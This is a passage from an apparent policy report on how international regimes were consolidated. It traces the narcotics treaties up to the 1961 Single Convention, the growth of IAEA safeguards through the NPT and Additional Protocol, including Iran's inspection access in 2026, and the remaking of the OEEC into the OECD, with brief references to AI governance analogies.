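| Legal basis | Separate treaties for the Paris office and the League | One constitution with legal personality, and a separate Pan American body | Unchanged |
| Standing machinery | Separate small staffs and budgets | One main secretariat and budget, with regional offices | Same structure, with far fewer staff and less money |
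| Authority | Conventions bind only states that ratify them | Regulations bind members that do not opt out | Same power, without the United States as a member |
| Common coverage | Overlapping memberships and different sanitary codes | Membership open to all states, common regulations with opt-outs | Largest funder outside |

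## Narcotic drugs: folding earlier treaties into the 1961 Single Convention

The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs is the main international treaty on opium, cocaine, cannabis and similar drugs. Governments adopted it in New York in March 1961 to replace the separate treaties they had made since 1912, and this was most of the consolidation. They also merged two small supervisory boards but did not create an organization with member states like the ITU or the WHO.

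### Nine treaties in four decades

Thirteen countries met in Shanghai in 1909 to discuss opium, mainly in China, but their delegates had no power to conclude a treaty. The United States pressed for a binding one, and by 1953 governments had signed nine agreements. The dates of entry into force come from Sinha (2001), *The History and Development of the Leading International Drug Control Conventions*, a paper for the Canadian Senate.

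| Agreement | What it added | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Hague convention, 1912 | Duty to pass national drug laws, but no supervisory body | 1915 for a few states, 1919 generally |
| First Geneva agreement, 1925 | Government monopolies on selling opium for smoking | 1926 |
| Second Geneva convention, 1925 | Import certificates, trade statistics and the Permanent Central Opium Board | 1928 |
| Limitation convention, 1931 | Limits on manufacture based on national estimates, and the Drug Supervisory Body | 1933 |
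| Bangkok agreement, 1931 | Further rules on opium smoking in the Far East | 1937 |
| Trafficking convention, 1936 | Criminal penalties for traffickers | 1939 |
| Lake Success protocol, 1946 | Transfer of the League of Nations' drug work to the UN | 1946 |
| Paris protocol, 1948 | Control of new synthetic drugs | 1949 |
| Opium Protocol, 1953 | Limits on opium production, with only seven countries allowed to export | 1963 |

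Each agreement bound only the states that joined it. The American delegation walked out of the second Geneva conference because other countries would not restrict drugs to medical and scientific use. China withdrew because the conference would not suppress opium smoking. Neither signed, so both continued to rely on the 1912 convention. The 1936 convention initially attracted only 13 countries, and the United States stayed out because it considered the text too weak.

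Traffickers exploited the gaps by shipping drugs through countries that had not signed. Around 1930, legal factories supplied much of the illegal market. *A forty-years' chronicle of international narcotics control* (Greenfield, 1968) describes a country with no previous narcotics industry that authorized three factories. In the first half of 1930, the country shipped 2,700 kg of heroin and 1,400 kg of morphine to Greece, but the Greek authorities reported that the drugs never reached their stated destinations.

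The treaties also placed few controls on plants. In *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs*, a historical note for the UN, Boister explains that states had only a general duty to control raw opium and no duty to regulate the growing of coca or cannabis.

### Why there were two boards

The Permanent Central Opium Board collected statistics on the drugs countries had made, traded and used, while the Drug Supervisory Body examined countries' estimates of what they would need. Krishnamoorthy (1962), who represented the Opium Board at the 1961 conference, calls this division "an accident of history". The delegates who created the estimates system in 1931 had no authority to give the Board new tasks without amending the 1925 convention that had established it, and some of the countries joining the 1931 convention had never joined the earlier one. The delegates also wanted medical experts to examine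 the estimates, and some thought it odd for one body to set limits and then supervise them.

By 1961 the two bodies shared a secretariat and held joint sessions. Three of the Supervisory Body's four members also sat on the eight-member Board. Krishnamoorthy had never heard anyone argue against merging them.

### How the estimates system works

The Single Convention kept the 1931 estimates system with small changes. Every year, each government tells the board how much of each drug it expects to use for medicine and science, how much it will turn into other drugs, and how much it wants in stock at the end of the year.

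Suppose a country neither makes nor exports morphine. It expects to use 100 kg next year and wants to raise its stock from 20 kg to 30 kg. Its estimate is 110 kg, which is also the most it may import. The exporting government must see an import certificate before it authorizes a shipment. If the country later needs 15 kg more, it can file a supplementary estimate with an explanation, and its limit rises to 125 kg.

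Now suppose the country files no supplementary estimate, imports 120 kg and uses 100 kg as planned. Governments report their imports and exports every quarter, so the board can see the excess. It may notify other governments, which must then stop authorizing morphine exports to that country for the rest of the year unless it files a supplementary estimate or a shipment is essential for treating the sick. The extra 10 kg also reduces what the country may import the following year. It starts that year with 40 kg in stock, so if it again expects to use 100 kg and finish with 30 kg, it may import only 90 kg.

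The board can ask a government to explain its figures, but it needs that government's consent to change them. If a government files no estimate, the board sets one itself, even for a country outside the convention.

The board can also act if a country's failure to carry out the convention seriously endangers its aims. It first asks for an explanation, and can then call for remedies or report the country to the other parties. Finally, it can recommend that they stop drug imports from the country, exports to it, or both. Each of these decisions needs two thirds of the board's members, and governments can ignore the recommendation. The board therefore has more power over a shipment above the estimate than over a general failure to follow the treaty.

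Greenfield estimates that about 30 tons of legally made morphine leaked into the illegal trade each year between 1925 and 1929, and says such leaks were insignificant by 1968. He was president of the board, so he had reason to stress its success. But he dates much of the improvement to the years just after the 1925 and 1931 conventions took effect. If he is right, governments had largely brought legal manufacture under control while the regime was still divided. Uneven membership, duplicated administration and the lack of rules on plants were stronger reasons for a new treaty than leaks from legal manufacture.

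### Thirteen years of drafting

The United States proposed a unified convention in May 1948. In August the UN's Economic and Social Council asked the Secretary-General to prepare a draft that would limit the production of raw materials, codify the existing treaties and simplify the drug control machinery. The Second World War had led governments to move the League's drug work to the UN, where officials reviewed the weaknesses of that work. The illegal trade had also grown. But the accounts of the negotiations do not connect the 1948 decision with any sudden event.

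A rival plan delayed the work. Leon Steinig, the head of the UN's narcotics division, proposed an international monopoly that would buy and sell the world's legal opium. Drug companies feared higher prices, and the American, Canadian, British, Dutch and French representatives defeated the plan, as Sinha recounts. France then suggested a stopgap opium treaty, which became the 1953 protocol.

The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, the UN body where governments make drug policy, considered three drafts of the Single Convention between 1950 and 1958. The first would have let an international body revise a country's estimates without its consent. Governments rejected this as an attack on their sovereignty. The second and third drafts borrowed heavily from the strict 1953 protocol.

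### A wider treaty on looser terms

Seventy-three states attended the final conference in New York from January to March 1961. India, Turkey and other producers of raw materials wanted weak controls on crops. Britain, Switzerland, West Germany and other manufacturing countries opposed restrictions on their drug industries. They also resisted the 1953 rules on cultivation because they feared that including them would reduce support for the new treaty. The Soviet bloc objected to powerful international supervisors. The United States, France, Sweden and Brazil were among those that wanted strict control.

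The delegates dropped or weakened several of the third draft's main provisions:

- **Opium exporters.** The draft had a closed list of exporting countries. Under the final text, countries that had exported opium in the previous ten years could continue, and others could enter the market. A newcomer had to notify the board if it planned to export up to five tons a year, or seek the Council's approval for more. The Council could only advise a country against exporting, but other parties could not buy from a large new exporter without the Council's approval.
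- **Embargoes.** The board could recommend an embargo but not impose one.
- **Dangerous drugs.** The draft would have let an international body ban the most dangerous drugs even for medical use. The final text left that decision to each government.
- **Stocks and inspections.** The delegates removed the limits on national opium stocks and the board's power to make local inquiries.

Harry Anslinger, the first head of the US Federal Bureau of Narcotics, preferred the 1953 protocol to the Single Convention. At his request, a UN journal published *The United States views on the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* (1963), which predicted that the new export rules would increase both legal production and smuggling. It also objected that governments could enter reservations to the board's main powers, including its right to set estimates for countries that submitted none. If every party did so,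 the board would have little authority. More than 70 countries had ratified the 1931 convention without any reservations to the estimates and statistics systems.

The American government was divided over the convention. Sinha reports that the State Department was content with it because it covered coca and cannabis and preserved American influence in the UN's drug bodies. But the United States refused to sign, and in 1962 it cast the only vote against a Council resolution supporting the treaty it had first proposed.

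In 1921 an American refusal stopped the merger of the health offices because every member of the Paris office had to consent. The Single Convention needed only 40 ratifications or accessions, so the United States could not block it. It came into force on 13 December 1964, less than four years after its adoption. The 1953 protocol had taken almost ten years to come into force, in March 1963, and 21 months later the Single Convention replaced it among the convention's parties.

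The difference in speed fits the trade-off between breadth and depth that Cihon and colleagues describe, though other features of the treaties may also have mattered. The 1961 terms were loose only by comparison with the 1953 protocol, and many of the obligations were new to governments outside that protocol. A country that let farmers grow opium, for example, had to license them and make them deliver their whole crop to a government agency.

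The United States joined in 1967 and then led a campaign for amendments. A 1972 protocol enlarged the board from eleven members to thirteen and strengthened its monitoring powers. It did not restore the 1953 limits on opium production, mainly because most governments worried about supplies.

### What the convention ended and what it changed

Among the states that joined it, the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* (1961) ended eight of the nine earlier agreements under its Article 44. The ninth, the 1936 trafficking convention, stayed in force except for its Article 9, on extradition, which a state could choose to keep. Boister explains that this let governments that wanted tougher criminal rules keep applying them among themselves.

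The old treaties remained in force for states that had not joined the Single Convention. The new board took over the old boards' duties towards those states, so governments could merge the boards without waiting for every state to join the new treaty.

Whether the Single Convention only codified earlier treaties is open to dispute. Bewley-Taylor and Jelsma (2012) argue in *Regime change* that it changed the regime itself, in Krasner's sense, by shifting its norms from regulating trade towards prohibiting non-medical use. Governments had to make unauthorized production, trade and possession punishable offences. They also had to end opium smoking within 15 years, and coca chewing and non-medical cannabis use within 25. The argument is stronger for coca and cannabis, whose traditional use earlier treaties had not prohibited, than for opium, since the first Geneva agreement of 1925 had already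 aimed to end the trade in opium for smoking. Producing countries such as India, Peru and Bolivia therefore faced demands that went well beyond codification.

The convention also gave the Commission on Narcotic Drugs the power to add a drug to the treaty's lists, known as schedules, on a recommendation from the WHO. Its decision binds each party as soon as that party receives notice. A government has 90 days to ask the Council to review the decision, but the Council's ruling is final, and the article contains no right to opt out like the one for WHO health regulations. The 1948 protocol had already let the WHO bring new addictive drugs under control, so this kind of authority was older than the merger.

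### One board from 1968

The International Narcotics Control Board began work on 2 March 1968, according to *The International Narcotics Control Board enters upon its functions* (1968). The two old boards had carried out the new board's duties for more than three years after the convention took effect, until a date chosen by the Council.

The Council elects the Board's members, three of them from a list of medical and pharmaceutical experts nominated by the WHO. The members do not represent their governments, and *The international system of narcotics control* points out that members of the old boards did not either.

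The secretariat caused more argument than the merger. The UN General Assembly had recommended that one staff serve both the Board and the Commission, to save money, and Krishnamoorthy thought the convention's wording ensured this. But under the 1967 arrangements, the Board kept a separate secretariat within the UN (UN Office on Drugs and Crime, 1967). The staff of the old joint secretariat moved to it, and Greenfield, the president of the older board, became president of the new one. As with the telegraph and radio unions, which shared a bureau in Bern, the merger was easy partly because the same people were already doing both jobs.

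### Three conventions again

During the drafting, Herbert May, a long-serving member of both old boards, had hoped for "a convention to end conventions", but by 1971 governments had signed another, the Convention on Psychotropic Substances. It covers drugs such as amphetamines, barbiturates and LSD, which the 1961 conference had left out partly to keep that treaty from becoming too complex. Greenfield had recommended a separate treaty rather than an amendment. Manufacturing countries secured weaker controls than the 1961 convention had placed on plant-based drugs, and the new treaty had no estimates system.

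In 1988 governments added a convention against trafficking, because the 1961 rules on criminal cooperation had proved weak. It covers matters such as money laundering and the chemicals used to make drugs.

The boundaries between the treaties are hard to justify on medical grounds. Cocaine falls under the 1961 convention and amphetamines under the 1971 one, though both are stimulants. Bewley-Taylor and Jelsma point out that THC, an active ingredient of cannabis, counts as a psychotropic substance on its own but as part of a narcotic drug while it remains in the plant. Governments nevertheless gave supervision of the 1971 convention to the same Board, rather than recreating the old division between boards.

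### The four tests

| Test | Before 1961 | After the 1968 merger | After 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Nine agreements | One main treaty, with most of the 1936 convention still in force | Three main treaties |
| Standing machinery | Two boards with a joint secretariat, and a UN commission | One board with its own secretariat inside the UN, and the same commission | Same board and commission |
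| Authority | Binding estimates, power to recommend stopping exports to a country | Binding estimates, power to recommend stopping imports as well, but reservations allowed | Stronger monitoring since the 1972 protocol |
| Common coverage | States bound by different combinations of treaties | Common rules for parties, with reservations and temporary exceptions | Broad membership, but different rules for different drugs |

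The UN's status list for the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961, as Amended by the Protocol* shows 186 parties.

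## Nuclear energy: from bilateral deals to IAEA safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes civilian nuclear energy and runs safeguards, the accounting and inspections that check whether governments divert nuclear material to weapons. When its founding treaty, the Statute, took effect on 29 July 1957, the United States did most of the checking itself, under separate agreements with the countries it supplied. Most of the consolidation came later, as governments handed this work to the agency during the 1960s and a treaty that took effect in 1970 made IAEA inspections compulsory for most of the countries that joined it.

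### The Baruch Plan

The first American plan was far more centralized. In March 1946 a US government committee concluded that inspection would not be enough as long as each country ran its own nuclear industry. It proposed an international authority that would own or operate every dangerous plant, including those that made enriched uranium or plutonium, the materials needed for a bomb. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented the plan to a new UN commission in June. He added that the authority should be able to punish violators and that no great power should have a veto over its decisions.

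The United States would give up its bombs only after the authority was working. The Soviet Union wanted governments to ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and only then to discuss controls. In 1947 it offered a system of reports and inspections similar to the one most states later accepted, except that it would also have covered the two superpowers. The Americans and their allies rejected this as inadequate. The commission ended its work in 1949 after 200 sessions.

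Fischer, an official who helped negotiate the Statute, writes in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* that Stalin and many other rulers would never have transferred so much power to an international body. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had also ordered an all-out effort to build a Soviet bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews other explanations, including Cold War tensions, secrecy, American domestic politics and a Soviet belief that the plan would lock in US dominance. That belief is easy to understand, since the Soviet Union would have had to stop work on its bomb while the United States still had bombs.

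### Atoms for Peace

In 1946, Congress tried to protect the American nuclear monopoly by banning the exchange of nuclear information, even for industrial use. The monopoly ended anyway when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Britain tested one in 1952. American companies also began to fear losing foreign customers to British and Canadian competitors.

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed a new agency that would collect uranium and other nuclear material from governments' stockpiles and distribute it for peaceful use. He hoped that this would gradually reduce both superpowers' stocks until neither could destroy the other in a surprise attack. He said the plan could start without a complete system of worldwide inspection.

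The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, objected that the plan would spread material suitable for weapons around the world. A reactor that generates electricity also produces plutonium. Gerard Smith, an American official, later recalled having to explain to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that Molotov understood the technology better than Dulles did.

The bank of nuclear material never worked as Eisenhower intended. The United States pledged 5,000 kg of uranium-235, but the Soviet Union pledged only 50 kg and Britain 20 kg. Meanwhile, the American arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960.

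The United States also began to supply other countries directly. Congress changed the law in 1954, and Turkey signed the first of the new cooperation agreements in May 1955. By the end of 1959 the United States had agreements with 42 countries. The buyers promised to use what they received only for peaceful purposes and accepted American safeguards, although under most of the agreements the IAEA would eventually take over the safeguards. The Soviet Union had 26 such agreements by 1968. Its customers had to promise peaceful use and return their used fuel, but it did not inspect them.

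### Why the agency had little to inspect

Eight Western and uranium-producing countries wrote the first draft of the Statute. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil joined them in 1956, and a conference of more than 80 states approved the text that October. The United States supplied the safeguards provisions, which it modelled on its own bilateral agreements. Where safeguards applied, inspectors would have access at all times to all relevant places, records and people. The agency's Board of Governors would report any violation it found to the UN Security Council.

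But joining the agency did not oblige a state to accept inspections. The agency could inspect only when it assisted a project or when governments asked it to. At the conference, Thailand proposed letting a state request safeguards on any of its own nuclear activities. Some delegates thought this naive because they could not imagine a government volunteering for inspections. The amendment passed, and it later gave the IAEA a legal basis for inspecting whole national programmes without changing the Statute.

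In 1957 the agency "had no safeguards and nothing to safeguard", Fischer wrote thirty years later in *Looking back*. Nuclear material was no longer scarce, so few countries needed the agency as a supplier. Many members of Congress preferred bilateral deals because these let them decide who received American material. The agency also had no detailed rules for inspections, and its Board could not agree on what they should cover. In 1958 India, with Soviet support, proposed postponing the creation of a safeguards division, but lost by 17 votes to 6.

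Western Europe was the only region outside North America and the Soviet Union planning to use nuclear power on a large scale, but it had its own inspectors. The six members of the European Communities had founded Euratom, a nuclear energy community, and in 1958 the United States agreed to let it apply safeguards to American supplies. Sterling Cole, the American who headed the IAEA, protested to Eisenhower. The US representative on the agency's Board warned that without a compromise "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished". The US government went ahead because it wanted to strengthen European institutions and tie West Germany to its neighbours.

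The agreement kept IAEA inspectors out of most of Western Europe until 1978. It also gave the Soviet Union less reason to support the agency, since inspectors would not be checking West Germany, whose nuclear industry worried the Soviets most.

### The first rules

Japan was the first country to accept IAEA safeguards. In 1959 the Board approved special arrangements for a Japanese research reactor and its Canadian uranium, but only after several days of debate. Members realized they could not repeat this for every shipment.

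The Board adopted its first general safeguards document, INFCIRC/26, in January 1961. It covered reactors with a thermal output of less than 100 megawatts, which were mostly used for research. Separate rules for inspectors followed in June. The agency normally had to give a week's notice of a visit, and the host government could reject individual inspectors and send officials to accompany those it accepted. The first inspection took place in Norway in 1962.

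In 1963 the Board extended the safeguards rules to reactors of any size. The Soviet Union voted for the change in June, after years of opposing safeguards, and its ambassador told surprised colleagues that his country had always considered safeguards the agency's most important task. The Board then rewrote the rules as INFCIRC/66, which it approved in 1965. In 1966 it extended them to plants that extract plutonium from used fuel, and in 1968 to plants that make new fuel.

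The Soviet Union changed its position several months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, so the shock of the crisis may have helped. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French nuclear official, attributed the change mainly to improved relations after the crisis. Fischer also mentions the Soviet Union's experience with China, which it had helped to develop a bomb before the two countries fell out. But he thinks the underlying cause was Soviet concern about West Germany's growing nuclear programme. That concern predated the crisis and had not been enough to win Soviet support for safeguards in the 1950s, so better relations with Washington probably help explain the timing.

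### Transferring the American checks in Japan

Japan had suggested in 1958 that the IAEA take over the checks under its bilateral agreement with the United States. The three parties signed a transfer agreement on 23 September 1963. It covered two large reactors and eleven smaller reactors and test facilities. The text in "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Government of Japan* (1963) sets out the procedure. A shipment of several kilograms of enriched uranium fuel, for example, would go through these steps:

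1. The United States and Japan jointly notify the IAEA, normally within two weeks of the fuel's arrival.
2. The IAEA adds the fuel to an inventory, unless it says within 30 days that it cannot apply safeguards to it.
3. While the fuel is on the inventory, the United States suspends its own safeguards rights over it.
4. Japan keeps records and sends regular reports, and the IAEA can inspect the fuel and the reactor.
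5. Japan reports any plutonium the reactor produces, which comes under safeguards from the moment of production.
6. If Japan sends the fuel to a third country, it comes off the inventory only if IAEA safeguards or similar checks continue there.

The United States also agreed not to use any plutonium it received that was produced under the agreement for military purposes, though it could place an equal amount of other material under safeguards instead.

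If the Board found a violation, it would first tell the government to correct it. If the government failed to do so and was using the material for military purposes, the Board had to report it. The Board could also cut off assistance and ask the United States to demand the material back. The agency could suspend the country's membership rights, but only with the approval of its General Conference, which includes all members. Disputes could go to binding arbitration, but the Board could require the parties to carry out its decisions in the meantime.

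The transfer was limited and temporary. The agreement exempted mines, some very small reactors and small quantities of material, such as up to 200 grams of plutonium in the whole country. It ran for four years, and any party could end it on six months' notice. Changes to the IAEA's safeguards rules applied only if the parties agreed. The agency paid for its own inspections. The parties later extended the agreement, according to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement for the Application of Safeguards* (1963).

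Japan was unusual in wanting the transfer. Fischer writes that every other country with an American agreement objected at first. They knew the American inspectors and got on well with them, whereas the IAEA might send someone from a hostile country. But many agreements were due for amendment, and the buyers still needed American supplies. The United States therefore insisted on IAEA safeguards in new and amended agreements, except with Euratom. In the mid-1960s, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy heard that in the previous year six countries had accepted amendments permitting the transfer.

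By June 1964 the IAEA had safeguards agreements covering 36 reactors in 11 states. Six years later, its Board had approved agreements with 32 states for 78 reactors and four other plants. The safeguards budget rose from $354,000 in 1965 to almost $1.3 million in 1970.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and INFCIRC/153

These agreements usually covered only particular plants or supplies. A country could accept inspections at an imported reactor and build another without them. France had tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and the two superpowers now had a common interest in stopping more countries from doing the same.

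The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect on 5 March 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. The treaty does not require inspections in the five states it recognizes as nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected to this difference in 1967, according to the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*. The United States later signed an agreement for safeguards on its own territory, and the agreement took effect in 1980.

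A committee open to all IAEA members worked out what the new agreements should contain. Forty-eight states took part, and the Board approved the result in 1971 as INFCIRC/153. Each state must keep a national account of its nuclear material, and the IAEA verifies the account with its own measurements.

The accounting covers one plant, or one section of a plant, at a time. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships out 180 kg. It should have 520 kg left. If a count shows only 518 kg, inspectors must decide whether the missing 2 kg is due to measurement error or diversion. Such differences are hard to avoid when a plant handles material as liquid or powder. In a 1967 trial at an American plant that processed ten tons of used fuel, the unexplained difference was less than 0.3 per cent.

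INFCIRC/153 covered far more material than the earlier agreements but gave inspectors less freedom inside each plant. At the insistence of the Euratom countries, it limited routine inspections to agreed "strategic points". These inspections covered only the material and sites that a government had declared. The IAEA could ask for a special inspection with wider access, and the Board could demand one if it considered the matter urgent and essential.

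India, Israel and Pakistan stayed outside the NPT. At the end of 1995, the IAEA was still inspecting only certain plants in each of them under the older rules.

### Euratom keeps its inspectors

West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg refused to ratify the NPT until they knew how it would affect Euratom. They wanted Euratom to carry out the safeguards while the IAEA made only spot checks. The IAEA refused because the treaty gave it the task.

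Under a compromise signed in 1973, Euratom and the IAEA inspect the same plants and coordinate their visits to avoid unnecessary duplication. Euratom's inspectors were to spend more days at each plant than the IAEA's. The agreement took effect in 1977, but the two sides did not settle the last important details until 1979. Japan obtained similar terms, provided that its national system was as effective and independent as Euratom's. IAEA negotiators said that the reasons for these arrangements were purely technical and organizational. Fischer calls that "a convenient fiction" and says the arrangements were necessary to get West Germany and Japan to ratify.

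The Pan American health bureau kept its separate identity by also becoming a regional office of the WHO. Euratom kept more independence because it had its own legal powers and never became part of the IAEA.

### Chernobyl and Iraq

Fischer observes that governments usually kept the IAEA at a distance when nuclear energy was doing well and gave it a larger role when something went wrong. The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet government was slow to tell its neighbours. Five months later, IAEA members adopted two conventions.

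The first convention requires a government to notify the IAEA and affected countries promptly of an accident that could send dangerous radiation across a border, but notification of accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. The second lets a government ask for emergency help through the IAEA, but others decide whether to provide it. Both bind only the states that join them, and neither lets the IAEA inspect reactors for safety or shut them down. Governments probably agreed so quickly because the conventions required little of them and the agency already existed.

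The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War led to stronger powers for the IAEA. Iraq belonged to the NPT and had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. The Hudson Institute explains that Iraq worked on weapons while inspectors checked its declared activities. The IAEA already had the right to request special inspections, but it needed some reason to suspect an undeclared site.

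In May 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that states can add to their existing safeguards. A state that accepts it must report much more, including nuclear research that doesn't involve nuclear material and exports of specialized equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, often with only 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples that may reveal traces of undeclared work. The protocol is voluntary. Brazil and Argentina, for example, long declined to sign it, and Iran signed in 2003 but did not ratify it. Exporting countries also tightened their rules through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal body, by requiring safeguards on a buyer's whole nuclear programme.

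### Iran in 2026

Inspectors still need the cooperation of the country they inspect. They have had no access to Iran's key nuclear facilities since Israel and the United States attacked the country in June 2025, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further strikes on nuclear facilities. By mid-September, inspectors had gone six months with virtually no access to any Iranian nuclear facility, according to Israel National News' *IAEA* (2026).

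Iran argues that routine inspections are "materially impracticable" while it is under attack, according to its state broadcaster (PressTV, *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression*, 2026). Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, says Iran is legally obliged to allow them. In June, Grossi expected inspectors to return under an interim deal between the United States and Iran (Pandey, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*, 2026). At a UN Security Council meeting in October, he was still urging Iran to grant access.

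The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium on 13 June 2025. It cannot establish how much there is now or where the uranium is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

The IAEA's Board can withdraw assistance from offenders, and the General Conference can suspend their membership rights on the Board's recommendation. A book review by the Toynbee Prize Foundation (2024) therefore goes slightly too far in saying that the agency has no authority to punish offenders. But the penalties matter little to a government that no longer depends on the agency's help. Stronger measures are up to the Security Council, where the five permanent members have the veto that Baruch wanted to exclude.

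### Did Hiroshima produce the IAEA?

The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 made governments take the control of nuclear energy seriously. That November, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada publicly proposed safeguards (Fischer, *Nuclear Safeguards*, 2007). But the Baruch Plan, the plan that followed most closely from the shock of the bombing, failed.

The IAEA opened almost twelve years after Hiroshima. By then the American nuclear monopoly had ended, Stalin had died, and several countries wanted to sell reactors. These changes explain the timing better than the bombing does. They also help explain why the new agency was weak, since its founders wanted to spread nuclear technology as well as control it. Inspections began only in 1962, and no worldwide treaty made them compulsory for its members without nuclear weapons until 1970. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA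 for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar agency for AI and acknowledges that the nuclear regime took decades to build.

Hatz cites research arguing that the NPT became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to limit the spread of weapons. The IAEA's history supports this. Its authority grew fastest after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on safeguards in 1963, and American control over nuclear supplies helped get reluctant buyers to accept safeguards. Chernobyl and Iraq then led governments to give the existing agency more powers.

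### The four tests

| Test | 1957 | 1970 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Permanent treaty and legal personality, but no general duty to accept safeguards | Same Statute, with a duty to accept safeguards under the NPT | Also two accident conventions and a voluntary protocol |
| Standing machinery | Secretariat, budget and a 23-member Board, but no inspectors | Safeguards department with inspectors and its own research division | Same structure, with a 35-member Board |
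| Authority | Broad inspection rights on paper, no safeguards in operation | Inspections of particular plants and supplies, full NPT safeguards still under negotiation | Checks on all declared material in most states, wider access where a state accepts the protocol |
| Common coverage | Open membership, with checks left to suppliers and Euratom | Separate agreements with 32 states, most of Western Europe outside | One model for most non-nuclear states, special terms for Euratom and Japan, only partial safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan |

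## Two bodies given a new purpose: OEEC to OECD and CSCE to OSCE

The Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC) helped divide American aid among European countries after the Second World War. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) was a series of talks between East and West during the Cold War. Both continued after their original work ended. In 1961 a new treaty turned the OEEC into the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a forum for rich countries to compare and discuss economic policy. In 1995 the CSCE became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which observes elections and sends missions to areas of conflict. The OSCE has offices and a large staff, but its members have never agreed on a founding treaty.

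### What the OEEC did

In June 1947 US Secretary of State George Marshall offered money for European recovery on condition that the Europeans planned its use together. Sixteen countries founded the OEEC in April 1948, and the western occupation zones of Germany also took part. The OEEC was a formal international organization from the start, with a treaty, a secretariat in Paris and a council whose unanimous decisions bound the members. It recommended how much aid each country should get.

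The OEEC's other main task was to revive trade within Europe. Most governments limited imports by quota, and most currencies could not be freely exchanged. Under the OEEC's Code of Liberalisation, members removed quotas from a rising share of their private imports from one another. The target rose from 50 per cent in 1949 to 90 per cent in 1955. A country with balance-of-payments trouble could put quotas back for a time, but it had to explain why to the other members.

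The European Payments Union, which opened in 1950, let each member offset its debts to some members against what others owed it, even in different currencies. Suppose France owed Belgium $50 million at the end of a month and Italy owed France $30 million. Before 1950, France could not simply use its Italian earnings to pay Belgium. Under the union, France owed the $20 million difference to the union. It paid a share of this in gold or dollars and received credit for the rest, and that share rose as its debt grew.

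By the end of 1958 most of this work was over. Marshall aid had stopped years earlier, and in December the main European governments made their currencies convertible for foreign holders and dissolved the payments union.

### The free trade area that failed

The OEEC's last big project was a free trade area for all its members. Six of them, including France and West Germany, had founded the European Economic Community (EEC), which would abolish tariffs among its members and charge a common tariff on goods from outside. Britain did not want to join, but it feared losing sales to the Six. It proposed a wider area that included the EEC, in which industrial goods would move without tariffs while each country kept its own tariffs on goods from the rest of the world.

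An OEEC committee under the British minister Reginald Maudling negotiated for about a year. Britain wanted to leave out most farm products and keep its trade preferences with the Commonwealth. The French government thought this would give British industry access to the continent while Britain gave up little in return, and the talks collapsed after it announced in November 1958 that it could not accept the plan. In January 1960, Britain and six other countries signed a convention creating the European Free Trade Association (EFTA). All but a few OEEC members now belonged to one of two rival trade blocs.

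The United States had supported the EEC for political reasons, but a Europe-wide preference area would have put American exporters at a further disadvantage. The United States also had a growing payments deficit and wanted the Europeans, whose economies had recovered, to pay for more of the aid to poor countries. In autumn 1959 it proposed reorganizing the OEEC. The American, British, French and West German leaders backed the idea in Paris that December.

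### The Group of Four

In January 1960 the 18 OEEC members, the United States and Canada asked four experts to work out how the twenty countries could cooperate better. The four came from the United States, Britain, France and Greece, so North America, EFTA, the EEC and the countries outside both blocs were each represented.

The United States asked for a convention "as simple, general and flexible as possible" in its submission to the group of 1 March, which is reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Mission at the North Atlantic Treaty Organization*. It wanted regular consultation on economic policy and a committee of aid donors, but it did not want the new body to duplicate the GATT, the world trade agreement, or to support trade discrimination in any way. Its position on the Code of Liberalisation was fairly mild, and it suggested only a review of which provisions, if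 any, should continue.

The Group of Four published its report, *A Remodelled Economic Organisation*, in April 1960. It proposed a new body called the OECD, with the United States and Canada as full members. Apart from the wider membership, the main difference from the OEEC was a new emphasis on growth and development, according to *Organization for European Economic Cooperation* (1960), a summary of press reports in the journal *International Organization*. Officials of the twenty governments started work on a draft convention in May, and ministers signed the final text on 14 December.

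### Why Congress mattered

The most important thing the members gave up was the trade code, one of the few sets of trade commitments that the Six and the Seven still shared. Some European governments wanted to keep it because they felt its rules protected them. But the United States insisted on dropping it, and got its way at a ministerial meeting in July 1960.

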